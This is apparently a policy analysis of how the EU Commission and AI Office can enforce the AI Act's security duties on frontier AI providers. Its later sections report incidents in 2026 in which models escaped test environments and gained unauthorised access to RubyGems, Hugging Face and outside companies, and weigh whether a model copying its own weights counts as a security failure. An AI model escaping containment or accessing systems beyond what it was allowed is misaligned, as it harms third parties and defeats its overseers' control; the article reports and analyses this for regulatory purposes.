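Anthropic may also have promised the AI Office more than its voluntary policy states. Since January 2026, it has used a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI safety law and "other regulatory requirements".

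OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The document's table of security measures closely follows the headings of Appendix 4. OpenAI says it encrypts weights, requires several people to approve access to them, limits the rate of access and screens its staff. It runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default, and tests its security through internal and external assessments.

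The framework describes these measures as protecting weights and other critical assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". It doesn't specify a type of attacker or a RAND level. The Code allows a public summary to omit these details, but without them a reader can't tell whether OpenAI is trying to keep out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The AI Office should be able to tell from the Model Reports.

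## Can the EU enforce these duties?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four powers to enforce the security duty, and it exercises them mostly through the AI Office. By early December, it had used only the mildest, the request for information.

### From a request to a fine

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Signatories already send the AI Office their Model Reports, so this power is most useful for getting the evidence behind those reports, such as the register of devices that hold a model's weights.

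If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it. The Commission can appoint outside specialists to carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can order compliance without first evaluating the model, but as adopted in 2024, this power covers only Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and EU representatives. If a provider's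 security is weak, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model before ordering improvements, restrict the model, or fine the provider.

The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Many cases will probably end this way, because this fixes the security problem without years in court.

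Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (also reported in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

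The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that took sensible precautions might therefore escape a fine even if a foreign intelligence service stole its model's weights. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

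### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

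Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, described those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked whether the companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they prevented people or AI from stealing them. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitored models after release.

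Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, so that figure doesn't show how many had to explain their security.

Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

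Virkkunen gave more detail in a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". By then, the Commission was also looking into two companies whose models had broken out.

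### The incidents of summer 2026

In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. In July, OpenAI disclosed a later incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

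OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to the headline of a report that Euractiv links to. But Soares says the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit the report the Act required on the RubyGems incident.

This is a serious weakness because the AI Office has few other ways to learn of an incident inside a company. The Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. They also warned that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices.

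OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* of 25 November. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

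On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. A formal investigation would go further than these requests, but it wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law.

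### Is a breakout a security failure?

Article 55 sets separate duties to reduce systemic risks and to protect the model, and a breakout could mean the provider breached either one. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, that would clearly be a security failure, because the provider would have lost control of a copy. In the Hugging Face case, the main reported harm was to another company, which fits the duty to reduce systemic risks better. The Commission told Soares that these risks include loss of control.

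It is less clear which duty covers the failure of the test environment itself. There are good reasons to call it a security failure. The Code treats a model as a possible insider threat and includes sandboxes among its security measures, recital 115 mentions the circumvention of safety measures, and Virkkunen listed breakouts under security. However, Article 55(1)(d) requires the model to be protected, and the purpose of a test environment is often to protect everyone else from it.

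Both duties probably apply if the model could have reached its own weights or the systems that guard them. Otherwise, the Commission would have a stronger case under the duty to reduce risks. It may already favor that duty, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

The choice affects what the Commission has to prove. In a security case, it would have to show that protection was not "adequate", a word the Act doesn't define. In a risk case, it could ask whether the company had considered that the model might break out and what the company did about that risk. A failure to report a serious incident, which is a separate breach of Article 55, would be even easier to prove.

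### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release.

According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market,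 and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission has given two answers. Its official position, in a statement to Soares, is that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This matches the Code. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower answer, according to Bot Mutiny. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

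The comparison explains why regulators want to act, but it has little basis in the Act's text. The exclusion ends when a provider places a model on the market, and the Act doesn't say that an accident with effects in the EU counts as doing so. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental breakout doesn't fit that definition well.

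The lifecycle argument is stronger. Under Article 52, a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before training ends. That rule would make little sense if the Act covered models only after release. Starting early also makes practical sense, because a thief can steal the weights before release. Still, a court could decide that only the duty to notify applies before release.

The Code can't settle this, because a voluntary document can't widen the scope of a law. But OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so they have accepted security measures that start before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the two companies are keeping these commitments, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face also suggests it thought the Act might apply, although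 it may just have been cautious.

A company can't use the exclusion for a model it has already released. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the Commission's case is much stronger, because the Act would cover the model even while OpenAI was testing it.

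The timing of the Hugging Face attack may also make it harder to fine OpenAI. The attack took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the EU can't punish it for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after 2 August, such as leaving a known weakness unfixed, so its question about what the companies have changed since the incidents could matter a lot.

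The Commission has a good case for enforcing these duties on models already on the EU market, a plausible but uncertain case for models that companies release later, and its weakest case for models they never release. That weakness will matter more if companies keep their most powerful models for internal use, since a thief would want those most.

### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

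The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to Stan. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that the AI safety unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to have 100 people working on safety, more than twice either count.

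If 5 to 15 companies are near the frontier, 36 people is about two to seven per company. Those people also cover biological weapons, manipulation and other risks, so few of them can spend their time on how a company stores its model weights. Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps.

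The Scientific Panel adds outside expertise. The Commission appointed 60 experts in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia, and they serve renewable 24-month terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. The panel can also request information itself if at least a third of its members agree. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that it is already useful, but it can't replace full-time staff who follow a company's security from month to month.

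Even with 100 people, the AI Office would depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. Article 92 gives it access to the model, which helps it test whether the model can design a weapon or hack a network. Testing the model won't reveal whether an employee has a copy of the weights on a laptop. That requires examining the company's networks, logs and buildings, and Article 92 doesn't mention such inspections.

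Companies have a reason to answer honestly because they can be fined for misleading answers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. The whistleblower tool may be particularly valuable for security because employees know about weaknesses that outsiders can't see. The Commission could also use Article 91 to request security test results, including the attacks that succeeded, which would be more informative than a list of policies.

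Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act, Soares reports. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but wants the Commission to give the AI Office more money, expertise and political support. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That may be true of the formal powers, although the dispute over testing leaves some doubt. The spokesperson did not address the complaint about staff.

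### Can the EU make foreign companies comply?

Most frontier AI companies are American, and their offices and servers are largely outside the EU. Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact. The Office's requests, fines and market restrictions apply to every provider on the EU market, including Meta, which hasn't signed the Code.

The Commission has a lot of financial leverage because fines depend on worldwide turnover. If a provider has a turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from the EU, the maximum fine is €600 million, a fifth of its annual EU sales. But if it left the EU to avoid future fines, it would lose €3 billion a year in sales, so it would usually do better to stay and improve its security.

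Restricting a model is a less suitable penalty for poor security. If the Commission orders an American company to withdraw a model from the EU, the weights stay on the same servers, where a thief can still steal them and use them against Europeans. The company also can't withdraw a model it hasn't released. Pandit made a similar point to Soares about breakouts, saying that a provider can claim it has fixed the problem, or shut down one model and use another. He suggested that regulators could instead require companies to restrict a model's internet access until they have solved the safety problem.
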